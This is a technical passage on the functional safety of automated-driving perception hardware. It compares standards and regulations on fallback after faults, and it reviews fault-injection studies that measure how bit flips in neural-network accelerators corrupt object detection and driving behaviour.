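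The software methods in ISO 26262 suit code that people write. An engineer can review the program that multiplies weights by activations, test every branch of it, and still learn almost nothing about whether the network recognises pedestrians. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses this gap by covering safety requirements for AI components, the selection and checking of training data, verification, the argument that the component is safe, and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less consensus.

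Its scope includes random hardware errors in AI components, alongside inadequate outputs and systematic errors. That makes it the natural place to address how a bit flip could lead to a missed pedestrian, but the developer must establish the link. Deciding which bit flips are dangerous requires a limit on output errors, such as Schorn's goal of at most three missed frames per second.

That decision affects how much hardware is needed to catch faults. Faults that cannot violate a safety goal count as safe in the single-point fault metric. If 95% of the faults in the 1,000 FIT chip never change the object list in a way that matters, only 50 FIT are dangerous, and mechanisms that catch 80% of those leave 10 FIT. If every fault is potentially dangerous, the mechanisms must catch 99% to reach the same 10 FIT. A supplier therefore benefits from a high percentage of safe faults, and neither ISO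 26262 nor ISO/PAS 8800 fixes that percentage for a neural network.

ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole vehicle. According to BSI's description of its scope, it provides guidance on safety by design, verification and validation, and post-deployment activities for Level 3 and 4 features, including those of trucks and buses. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published in 2025, so a supplier can correctly say that it does not apply to an older platform.

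Its predecessor, ISO/TR 4804, grew out of *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 white paper by a group of carmakers and suppliers. The white paper divided the system's capabilities into two groups. "Fail-safe" capabilities, which include perceiving nearby objects, may stop if their loss does little harm or if other capabilities compensate for it. "Fail-degraded" capabilities, which include driving within reduced limits, must continue until the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. Normal perception could therefore be labeled "fail-safe" even in a car that still needed some perception after a fault. The division is useful for writing requirements, but it doesn't specify the range the remaining perception must have or how long it must keep working.

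UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, concerns the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. The standard consists largely of topics that the argument has to address, each with a grade that determines whether the developer may omit it and with what justification. The topics include redundancy, fault detection, degraded operation and machine learning. The list helps developers notice problems they might have overlooked, such as what happens when the backup has already failed. However, UL 4600 sets no failure rate and prescribes no design, so two developers could both conform with very different amounts of redundancy. The quality of the result depends on how rigorously the independent assessor challenges the argument.

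### The handover rules of UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since 2023 allow lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. The regulation specifies numbers that the voluntary standards leave out.

When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. During the manoeuvre, it slows down inside the lane, or on an appropriate path if the lane markings are not visible, and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the whole sequence takes 19 seconds, as calculated in the previous section.

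The regulation makes an exception for severe failures, after which the system may start the manoeuvre at once and brake harder. The system may also fall short of the regulation's other requirements, but it must still aim to enable a safe handover to the driver. The regulation defines severe failures as very unlikely failures that affect safe operation, such as the failure of an electronic control unit. The failure of a single sensor counts only if something else makes the situation worse at the same time.

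Under Regulation 157, a car that loses one camera must be able to keep driving for at least ten seconds and then stop in its lane. If its only perception computer fails, that plausibly counts as a severe failure, and the regulation then requires less of the car when it is least able to steer. This exception covers only failures with a very low probability, so a manufacturer cannot use it for a computer that fails often, but the car still has no view of the road when such a failure happens. An engineer who designs only to Regulation 157 could conclude that a second computer is optional. The calculation for the 1,000 m curve shows why that would be unwise.

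### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common vehicle rules, adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations notified governments of it on 30 July, and it enters into force on 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. According to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, it has no direct legal effect until a country writes it into national law.

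According to GlobalAutoRegs, the adopted Regulation consists of a text circulated in April 2026 and June amendments that changed the fallback requirements, among other things. Many of the documents in circulation are proposals for guidance or later amendments, so anyone quoting the rules needs to check the version.

These rules contain far fewer numbers than Regulation 157. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must also let auditors examine the safety management system and must show that their test environments are credible, as UN News (2026) reported.

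#### The fallback duty

The rules distinguish features that need a fallback user, called ADSF-1, from features that do not, called ADSF-2. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vendor AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 vehicle must go to a mitigated risk condition automatically if the user is unavailable or does not respond.

The ADS must first detect that something is wrong. The Regulation refers to "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities", and a proposed explanation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs gives the three words no separate meanings. Engineers who are used to separating faults from failures could misread the UN text by applying that distinction to it. Together, the three words cover any failure in the system's ability to drive within its intended conditions. That includes warning signals from other vehicle systems, faults inside the ADS, and faults without a warning signal that a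 human driver would have perceived. The last group is demanding because the ADS needs some way to detect problems that a driver would feel, such as a loose wheel.

The rules then determine when the vehicle must go to a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the process is expected to vary with the situation and the capabilities of the system. The dependence on system capabilities is a problem for fault tolerance. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates two meanings of "minimal risk condition" that people often confuse. The attainable condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given all its limits, including those of a damaged ADS. The expected condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for weaknesses of the ADS.

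If two cars have a computer fault on a motorway with a free hard shoulder, one may have enough redundancy to pull over, while the other can only brake in its lane. Both meet the attainable standard, which is lower for a car with less redundancy. Only the car that brakes in its lane fails the expected standard. The Center links the attainable meaning to SAE International's formal definition and the expected meaning to much of everyday usage.

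The UN drafters have not settled the point. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from April 2026, would clarify that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their intended conditions. This is closer to the expected meaning, though "aim to" does not require the feature to succeed. Another paper from the same month, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), recommended omitting an explanation of how fallback differs between the two kinds of feature because the group had not fully explored the difference. Until it does, designers would be safer specifying the expected condition and justifying every exception.

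An annex table in the same list of papers includes a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² next to the phrase "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The figure matches the one in Regulation 157, but a single table entry is weak evidence of a general braking limit. A designer should confirm the threshold's purpose in the final text before using it for an emergency stop.

#### Describing the response to failures

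The rules come closest to prescribing an architecture where they specify what the safety case must contain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the amendment tabled for the June vote on the Global Technical Regulation. The amendment would require the manufacturer to describe how the feature responds to failures, "including fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems, or removal of automated driving functions". Regulation 157 has a similar list in its annex on functional safety.

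Because the list uses "or", a manufacturer can choose redundancy, diversity or switching the function off. Redundancy means a second system that can do the job. Diversity means that the second system works differently, so that one defect is less likely to disable both. The manufacturer must explain its choice, but it does not have to duplicate the system. It must also show that the choice meets the overall requirement of no unreasonable risk. Switching perception off and braking could be convincing for a parking shuttle, but to accept this for a driverless motorway vehicle, an assessor would have to believe that the vehicle can stop safely from 130 km/h without perception.

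Much depends on that assessor, because the rules also give manufacturers flexibility in the evidence they provide. Proposed guidance on one of the testing paragraphs relates "sufficient" to the scope of tests performed on the fallback response. It encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios, and drops earlier references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. A manufacturer could therefore defend injecting a handful of faults on a test track or many thousands in simulation.

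This flexibility is useful because a rule that required two identical computers would have mandated a design that offers no protection against a shared software bug. It would also have imposed that design on slow vehicles that do not need it. However, two approved vehicles could differ greatly in redundancy, so approval is weak evidence of how much a vehicle has.

#### Reporting and pending changes

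In-service monitoring is supposed to reveal weak fallback designs after launch. Manufacturers must report cases in which the ADS fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it should. SAE's *ADS* (2026), another proposal on the guidance, notes that the regulatory text does not require a report when the vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place. The Regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place, nor does it require a report of conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre. A fleet that regularly stopped in fast lanes after computer faults could therefore have nothing to report under this heading, although a crash would be a separate matter.

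In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed changing the rules so that a vehicle falls back to a mitigated risk condition, instead of starting a deactivation procedure, if there is too little time for a handover (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A fault at motorway speed will nearly always leave too little time. The register *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes a work plan that seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, put forward in November. The plan includes at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029. The UN working party adopted a non-binding guidance document in September, which was already under revision by November.

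### The European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets the EU's own rules for driverless vehicles. Its technical annex covers driving under failures separately. The ADS must detect malfunctions and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if a failure prevents it from driving on. As in the UN rules, the manufacturer chooses the architecture. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) is a companion guide for applicants.

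Manufacturers have so far used this regulation within a small-series scheme, which allows up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment from March 2026, adds technical requirements for automated valet parking so that the EU can lift the limit for that use. The car must not exceed 30 km/h, and it must go directly to a minimal risk condition when it detects that it has been damaged. Braking at 4 m/s² from 30 km/h takes about 2 seconds and 9 m, so an immediate stop is a sensible default.

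A valet-parking system may use sensors installed in the car park. If it relies on information from outside the vehicle, the amendment requires the "availability, compatibility and security" of that information to be ensured while the feature operates. The general UN and EU texts contain no such explicit availability requirement for a source of perception. The clause gives no failure rate, and a car that stops when the signal disappears might satisfy it, but an operator would struggle to justify letting cars depend on a single ceiling camera.

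### China

China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, on 30 July 2026, to take effect on 1 July 2027. It replaces a voluntary 2024 standard that covered both normal driving and fallback, according to Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024). Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that the new standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking.

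SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a briefing for European companies, reports that the system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it has to exit. Approval involves a review of the company's safety processes, an audit of its safety file and third-party tests. China's industry ministry regards the standard as covering all the core technical requirements of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and adding more detailed national ones. The obligatory third-party tests are the clearest difference from the UN approach. They may expose a weak fallback more reliably than an audit of the safety file would, if the testers inject faults into the perception computer as well as driving the car through difficult traffic.

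Local rules can be more specific about what must happen after a vehicle stops. Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, in effect since 30 October 2026, require a minimal-risk response and require that staff be dispatched to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. The earlier comparison of lane and shoulder assumed a standing time of 15 minutes, but the actual exposure could be longer because the car may still be there after staff are dispatched.

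### The United States

The United States helped write the Global Technical Regulation but has no equivalent federal rule. In January 2026, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, invited comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), including on possible conflicts with existing US safety standards. Parties to the 1998 agreement should start a national process to incorporate a global regulation after its adoption, but they can decline by giving written notice of why.

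In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, written before the June vote, the law firm Sidley expects the United States not to adopt the UN text. Sidley explains that federal standards must be specific and objective, and that manufacturers certify their own compliance with them. An argument that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk does not fit easily into that system. Sidley still expects the UN text to influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence.

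A developer can currently sell a driverless vehicle in the United States without showing any federal agency how its perception system handles a fault, provided the vehicle meets the ordinary safety standards. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, which is a strong incentive but not a check before sale. Some states require more. California's vehicle code requires an autonomous vehicle to be able to stop completely if the technology fails and the operator does not take control. Texas's 2025 law on driverless commercial vehicles requires them to be able to reach a minimal risk condition. Neither law specifies how well the vehicle must perceive its surroundings while it stops.

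### The documents compared

| Document | Binding? | Requires continued operation after a fault? | Names an architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | No | Only if the developer's own safety goal does | No |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | No | No, faults are outside its scope | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | No | No | No |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | No, guidance only | Only as guidance | No |
| UL 4600 | No | The safety case must address degraded operation | No |
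| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, in countries that apply it | Yes, for at least 10 s and then until the stop, with less after a severe failure | No |
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes, from 30 January 2027 in countries that apply it, barring objections | Yes, until a mitigated risk condition, with no set duration | No, the manufacturer describes its own |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Only through national law | As for Regulation 185 | No, as for Regulation 185 |
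| EU Regulation 2022/1426, amended 2026 | Yes | Yes, until a minimal risk condition | No |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Yes, from 1 July 2027 | Yes, through a minimal risk manoeuvre | Apparently not |
| US federal rules | No rule specific to automated driving | No | No |

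## Measuring what hardware faults do to perception

How much protection a perception chip needs depends partly on how many of its faults could make the object list dangerously wrong. Engineers measure this by fault injection, deliberately putting faults into a system and recording the consequences.

### The steps of an injection experiment

The engineer first chooses a fault model, which is the kind of fault to imitate, such as a flipped bit or a wire stuck at zero. The engineer then chooses where to insert the fault, such as in a register or a stored weight, and when, such as at a particular clock cycle or moment during a drive. The engineer also chooses a workload, which is either the network with its input images or a whole driving scenario. The engineer runs the workload once without a fault (the "golden run"), repeats it with the fault and compares the results.

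In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, a simulated accelerator first classifies an image without faults. It then classifies the same image many more times, each time with one bit flipped in a random storage cell at a random clock cycle.

Every run ends in one of four ways:

- **Masked:** the output is the same as in the golden run.
- **Detected:** the hardware reports an error.
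- **Hang:** the run does not finish. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, stop waiting after twice the normal running time.
- **Silent corruption:** the output is different and the hardware has reported nothing.

For perception, silent corruption is too broad a category, because many changed outputs are harmless. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* therefore separates bit flips that only shift the network's output scores from flips that change its answer. In a simple three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, up to about 25% of flips in the most sensitive registers changed the answer. The worst case was about 2.5% for a network with more built-in redundancy reading the same digits. It rose to 30% for a version of that network trained on small colour photographs, probably because this version was only 71%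 accurate without faults and had little margin for error. All three networks used the same accelerator design, so a supplier's figure for one network is weak evidence about another.

### What a single flipped bit can do

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. If *e* is the number stored in the exponent bits and *m* the fraction stored in the mantissa, the value is ±(1 + *m*) × 2^(*e* − 127). A weight of 0.5 has *e* = 126, or 01111110 in binary, and *m* = 0. Flipping one bit of it gives very different results depending on the position:

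| Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The first flip has a far smaller effect than ordinary camera noise. The fourth effectively deletes the weight, which seldom matters in a network with millions of weights. The last flip raises *e* from 126 to 254, making the weight so large that its term far exceeds every other term in the sum. If the activation it multiplies is 2 or more, the product is too large for the format and becomes infinity.

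In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) found that bit flips in the mantissa had no relevant effect on object detectors, and that weight faults caused damage almost entirely through the highest exponent bit. Trained weights lie close to zero, so that bit is normally 0 and flipping it makes the weight huge. When an activation is larger than 2, its highest exponent bit is already 1, and the next two bits become the dangerous ones.

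Many accelerators use eight-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers, which limits the damage from a bit flip. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by only 128, for example from 5 to −123. The accumulators that hold the running sums are more exposed because they need 32 bits, and a flip near the top changes a sum by about a billion. The accelerator in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* then clips each sum to the range from −128 to 127, so the flip can push an activation only to the end of that range. Its accumulators were still the most sensitive registers, while its eight-bit registers masked most faults. Results from floating-point networks, which include most of the object-level results below, may therefore be too pessimistic for an eight-bit accelerator.

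### Realism and cost at four levels

A gate-level simulation models the individual logic gates of a chip and lets the engineer hold any wire at 0 or 1. Tung and colleagues worked at this level. A register-level simulation is coarser and models how data moves between registers in each clock cycle. Software injection leaves out the chip and changes weights or activations directly in a running network. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) compares register-level simulation and software injection on the same networks. Whole-vehicle injection puts the fault into a complete driving system in simulated traffic. In the most realistic version, hardware-in-the-loop, the driving software runs on a real embedded computer, as in *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026).

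| Level | Main strength | Main weakness | Example of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Shows what a broken gate does to results | Too slow for a complete driving network | Over 3 million simulator hours for one campaign (Tung and colleagues) |
| Register | Includes control signals and masking by the hardware | Leaves out defects inside the gates | 76 minutes for one network layer on a full chip model, 6 seconds for the multiplier array alone (Tonetto and colleagues) |
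| Software | Covers whole networks and millions of faults | Ignores how the chip masks or spreads a fault | 6.6 hours for a campaign on the network ResNet50 (Tonetto and colleagues) |
| Whole vehicle | Shows whether a wrong output causes a crash | Allows few runs, so it can miss rare faults | 12 minutes per run on real hardware (Yuan and Kurdahi) |

Software injection is popular because it is fast, but it can overstate how often faults change a network's answer. Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers and found that it did so by a factor of 5.3 on average. The overstatement arises because software injection ignores faults that disappear inside the chip, such as a corrupted weight that is multiplied by an activation of zero.

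Dividing every software result by 5.3 would not fix the problem, because the factor ranged from 1.6 for one network to 11 for another. The second network was ten times as vulnerable as the first when measured by software injection alone, but only one and a half times as vulnerable when the hardware was included.

Software injection also leaves out some faults, such as flipped control bits. Each multiplier in the simulated array has a control bit that marks incoming data as valid, and flipping it makes the multiplier skip a step. Another control bit makes the multiplier take over the sum from the unit above, and if it flips at the wrong moment, the error spreads down the whole column.

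The extra realism can add little simulation time. Tonetto and colleagues simulated only the small block of multiplications containing the fault at register level and ran everything else as ordinary software, which took 6% longer on average than software injection. For accelerators built around such an array, speed is no longer a good reason to leave out the hardware, provided the engineer can get the chip's design files. A carmaker that buys a finished SoC usually has to ask the supplier for them.

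### NVIDIA's gate-level study

Most software injectors represent a hardware fault's effect on software as one flipped bit in one number. Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested this assumption on a gate-level model of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). They held single wires at 0 or 1 while the model ran 63 micro-benchmarks, short programs that add or multiply numbers in various formats. They recorded about 25,000 silent corruptions and 28,000 runs that hung or ended in a detected error.

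The silent corruptions contained about 600 million wrong values. Of these, 50.68% had become zero and 1.01% were infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an invalid result. The other 48.31% were ordinary-looking numbers with flipped bits. Single-bit flips never made up more than 40% of this group, whereas an earlier study of ordinary processors reported 72 to 98%. The exponent bits flipped least often. The wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals in memory because the GPU processes data in groups of 32.

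These percentages are shares of wrong values, not of faults. Each silent corruption produced about 24,000 wrong values on average, so a few very destructive faults can dominate the totals. Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks, mostly by setting values to zero. Each fault in the arithmetic units corrupted fewer values, but these units have more faults because they occupy most of the chip.

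The large share of zeros may also depend on the test set-up. The output memory initially contained zeros, so a fault that prevented a result from being written left a zero in its place. In a car, the memory might still hold activations from the previous frame, so the same fault would leave plausible old data, which could be harder to notice than a block of zeros.

Earlier studies based on single bit flips are still useful for the faults they resemble. Radiation can flip one cell in a memory without error correction, and a single bit flip in a weight is a fair model of that. It is a poor model of broken logic. It can exaggerate the damage by hitting the highest exponent bit as often as any other, and understate it by changing one number where a real fault might change thousands. A single-flip study cannot show which effect is larger. This objection applies to flips in the numbers that software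 sees, but not to a single flip in a simulated hardware register, which can spread through the circuit as a real one would.

Tung and colleagues propose that software injectors use the error patterns measured for each part of the chip. This is sensible, but designers of driving computers cannot use the numbers directly. The study covers permanent faults, not the brief ones that radiation causes. It modelled a cut-down data-centre GPU with two processing blocks, and the programs did not include a driving network. The percentages also do not give the number of silent corruptions to expect per billion hours.

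In *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues (2024) injected errors into a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. The errors followed patterns from neutron-beam experiments and corrupted whole rows, columns or blocks of a layer's output. The team called an error critical if it changed at least 1% of the pixels or made a class of object appear or disappear. Without protection, 19% of the injected errors were critical on synthetic street scenes and 23% on real ones.

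Iurada and colleagues started with errors that had already reached the output of a layer, and only about 1% of them were masked. A masking rate for hardware faults would also have to include the many faults that never reach a layer's output, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict studies in which most faults have no effect.

### Counting missed and invented objects

Researchers usually score object detectors by average precision, which combines missed and invented objects across a set of images into one number. Qutub and colleagues show that this number can be badly misleading about the effects of hardware faults. They flipped one random bit per image in three common detectors. When the flipped bit was in a weight, YOLOv3's average precision on a set of driving images fell from 89.4% to 34.4%, although the detections changed in only about 3% of the images. In those images, the detector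 reported so many phantom objects with high confidence that the score for the whole set dropped sharply.

Average precision can also understate the effect of faults, which is the more dangerous error. In another detector, Faster R-CNN, bit flips in the activations changed average precision by less than 0.1 percentage points on the same driving images. However, the flips silently corrupted the output for 0.7% of the images, and in those images the detector lost a third of the objects it had correctly found before.

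Qutub and colleagues therefore count the images in which a fault silently changes the number of missed or invented objects. Across the detectors and image sets, this happened in 0.4 to 1.8% of images with an activation fault and 1.5 to 4.2% of images with a weight fault. They measured the severity separately:

| Detector, driving images, activation faults | Invented objects per corrupted image | Correct detections lost | Image area covered by phantoms |
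|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 36 | 41% | 62.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0 | 33% | 0% |

This way of counting fits a hazard analysis much better than a single accuracy figure, which cannot show whether a fault causes missed objects or phantoms. The two can have different ASILs, as they do in Schorn's analysis. YOLOv3's failures are also easier to notice than Faster R-CNN's, because a frame with dozens of new objects covering most of the view is suspicious, whereas a frame missing a third of its objects looks like a road with less traffic.

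Even these counts score a missed parked car 80 metres away the same as a missed pedestrian directly ahead, so an engineer still has to weight the misses by position or test them in a driving simulation.

### From wrong frames to crashes

In a closed-loop test, the car's actions determine what it sees next. If a phantom object makes it brake, the following frames show the road from a slower car. Only closed-loop fault injection shows whether a perception error leads to a collision.

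*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known early experiments, which injected faults into driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Random faults injected in about 5,000 runs over several weeks caused no hazards, which the study defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or leaving the lane. In the runs with a random bit flip in the GPU, 1.9% of the flips silently changed a driving command, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% crashed or froze the software, which would leave a car without perception unless it had a backup.

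Jha and colleagues then searched for dangerous faults deliberately. They defined a safety margin

δ = *d*(safe) − *d*(stop),

where *d*(safe) is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*(stop) is how far it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. A Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each part of the driving system affects the next, predicted δ after each possible fault without a full simulation. One example is a car at 33.5 m/s whose margin has just shrunk from 20 m to 2 m because another vehicle has cut in. A throttle error that would be harmless a few seconds earlier now causes a crash.

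Simulating all 98,400 faults on the list would have taken 615 days. The search picked out 561 in less than four hours, and 460 of these did cause hazards. The hazards occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes, which helps explain why random injection had missed them. However, each fault on the list replaced a software module's output with an extreme value, which a real bit flip may rarely do, so the results show where the driving system is fragile but can't be used to estimate how often it will fail.

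#### Why most wrong frames do no harm

One wrong frame has little time to affect the car, because the next frame usually replaces it within a fraction of a second. Tracking software also compares each object list with earlier ones and gives little weight to an object that appears or vanishes only once. Other sensors may still detect an object that the frame missed, and the controller smooths sudden changes in the commands. Often no object is close enough for the error to cause a collision. If the car does speed up by mistake, it brakes once later frames show a smaller gap to the object ahead. In one run, Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle command in 30 consecutive frames, and the car compensated by braking.

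No vehicle was following the car in these tests, so needless braking for a phantom object could not cause a rear-end collision.

How much disturbance a system tolerates depends on the manoeuvre. Yuan and Kurdahi report results from a hardware-in-the-loop platform introduced in *ADDT* (2025). The driving software runs on an NVIDIA Jetson computer, and a separate workstation simulates the road and the cameras. The platform can drop camera frames or flip bits in the processors. When it dropped 10% of frames, the car completed 94% of car-following runs but only 55% of overtaking runs.

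The cameras delivered ten frames a second, so a loss of 10% is one frame a second on average. Schorn's safety goal allows missed objects in up to three frames a second. Dropping a frame is not quite the same as missing an object, and a run can go uncompleted without a crash. Even so, a limit that is reasonable for one driving system could be far too loose for another, so each developer has to test it.

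Bit flips in perception did less harm on this platform than flips in planning, and flips in the control software did the most. Errors in perception pass through more stages that can filter them out, while a wrong steering command goes straight to the wheels. These experiments injected only one, three or five flips per run, so they don't establish that perception needs little protection.

Yuan and Kurdahi also use a language model to write test scenarios that imitate the effects of faults, which cuts preparation for each type of fault from an estimated 12 hours to 10 minutes. The generated tests ranked the manoeuvres in the same order as the original tests, but gave a success rate of 62% instead of 55% for overtaking with 10% of frames missing. They are useful for finding weak spots quickly, but they overestimate success where performance is worst, so they can't serve as evidence in a safety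 case.

#### Why a persistent fault is different

Nearly all of these defences rely on errors in successive frames being unrelated. A tracker might accept an object only if it appears in at least 10 of the last 15 frames. If a phantom appeared at a given spot in 1% of frames, independently in each frame, the chance of it appearing in at least 10 of 15 would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. But if a stuck bit produces the same phantom in every frame, the tracker accepts it after 10 frames, which is a third of a second at 30 frames a second.

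Qutub and colleagues applied this 10-in-15 rule to YOLOv3 with permanent faults, using a 126-frame driving video. About 3% of stuck bits in the weights caused lasting phantoms. When the stuck bit was the highest exponent bit, 96% of faults did, and the phantoms covered more than 81% of the image on average. That bit is one of 32 in each weight, so it accounts for the overall 3% (96% divided by 32). Lasting gaps, where real objects stayed missing, were much rarer.

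Flipped bits in stored weights also persist from frame to frame. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) tested such faults in OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system, as it drove in a simulator. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues flipped two bits at a time because common error-correcting memory repairs single flips but not double ones.

| Two flipped weight bits | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Collision |
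|---|---|---|---|
| None (fault-free) | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Random weights, random time | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Selected bits, random time | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Selected bits, selected time | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing of the fault. A transient error has to coincide with a dangerous scene to cause a hazard, but a persistent error will still be present when one occurs. Faults selected to steer the car to the right led to a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average, which leaves even an attentive driver very little time to react.

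The result for random weights probably understates the risk, because Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in that comparison, whereas their search could also choose exponent bits. Two flips chosen at random from all 32 bit positions would hit the highest exponent bit at least once about 6% of the time. If OpenPilot's network is as sensitive to that bit as YOLOv3, random flips would do noticeably more damage than the table shows. The selected faults represent the worst case or a deliberate attack. The real failure rate from accidental faults lies somewhere between the two results, but the experiment does not measure it.

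In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2025) offer a practical way to choose which faults to simulate. They first flipped the top bit of each of about 7.9 million weights in a lane-detection network and measured the error on a few chosen frames. Flips in layers 15 to 33 had no effect on the lane position, mostly because those layers serve other tasks. They then ran only the most damaging faults, 1,000 for each of nine driving scenarios, in a closed-loop simulation and checked the results on real hardware.

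In the first step, the largest error in the detected lane centre was 4 cm on a straight road, 50 cm on a winding road and 130 cm when another car crossed the lane markings. The car in the earlier motorway example had 87.5 cm to spare on each side, so testing only on straight roads would have made all of these faults look harmless.

### How many injections are enough

Suppose an engineer injects *n* random faults and all are detected. If the true share of faults that go undetected is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/*n* of faults go undetected.

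If none of 300 injected faults goes undetected, the upper limit on the undetected share is 1% at 95% confidence, which supports a claim of 99% coverage. A claim of 99.9% needs 3,000 injections. At 12 minutes per run on one hardware-in-the-loop platform, 300 injections take 60 hours and 3,000 take 25 days. If one fault goes undetected, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of injections, so a claim of 99% then needs about 475.

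A figure of 99% coverage can refer to all faults or only to dangerous ones. If 95% of faults are harmless, only about 15 of the 300 injections test whether the system catches dangerous faults. Catching all 15 supports a claim of only about 80% coverage of dangerous faults, and a claim of 99% would take about 6,000 injections. The 300 clean runs still show that no more than 1% of all faults are both dangerous and undetected, which is the quantity ISO 26262's single-point fault metric limits. A supplier who quotes "99% coverage" should say which meaning is intended.

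The rule also requires a random sample in which each part of the chip appears in proportion to how often it fails, so it does not apply to hand-picked faults. Hegde and colleagues quote 95% confidence and a 1% margin of error for their 1,000 runs per scenario, but acknowledge that the figures are pessimistic because they chose the worst faults. The driving scenes need to be random too, since we can learn little about a junction from 300 faults injected on one empty stretch of road.

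A fault-injection result holds only for the fault model used. In Jha and colleagues, 5,000 random injections caused no hazards, which puts an upper limit of 3/5,000, or 0.06%, on the hazard rate. But of the 98,400 extreme module outputs they listed, at least 460 caused hazards, a rate of 0.47%, nearly eight times that limit. The two figures are compatible because they describe different sets of faults in the same driving software. Likewise, 300 clean runs with flipped weights do not support any claim about a broken wire in the control logic.

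## Detecting a fault in time

A backup is useless until a check detects that the primary channel is wrong. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a test in which an image classifier in a proton beam got 61 images right and then labelled the remaining 39 "bird", although none showed a bird. The program kept running, the operating system logged no error, and every indicator of availability looked normal. The classifier gave a new answer about every 23 milliseconds, so the fault lasted at least 0.9 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels more than 30 m in that time.

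### The time budget

The motorway example left about half a second between the fault and a new steering command. Detection, decision and switchover have to share that time. A camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers one every 33 ms. If a fault occurs just after the network has finished an object list, the third bad list appears up to 100 ms later, so a check that needs three consistent frames can take up to 100 ms. The other figures in this budget are illustrative.

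| Step | Time |
|---|---|
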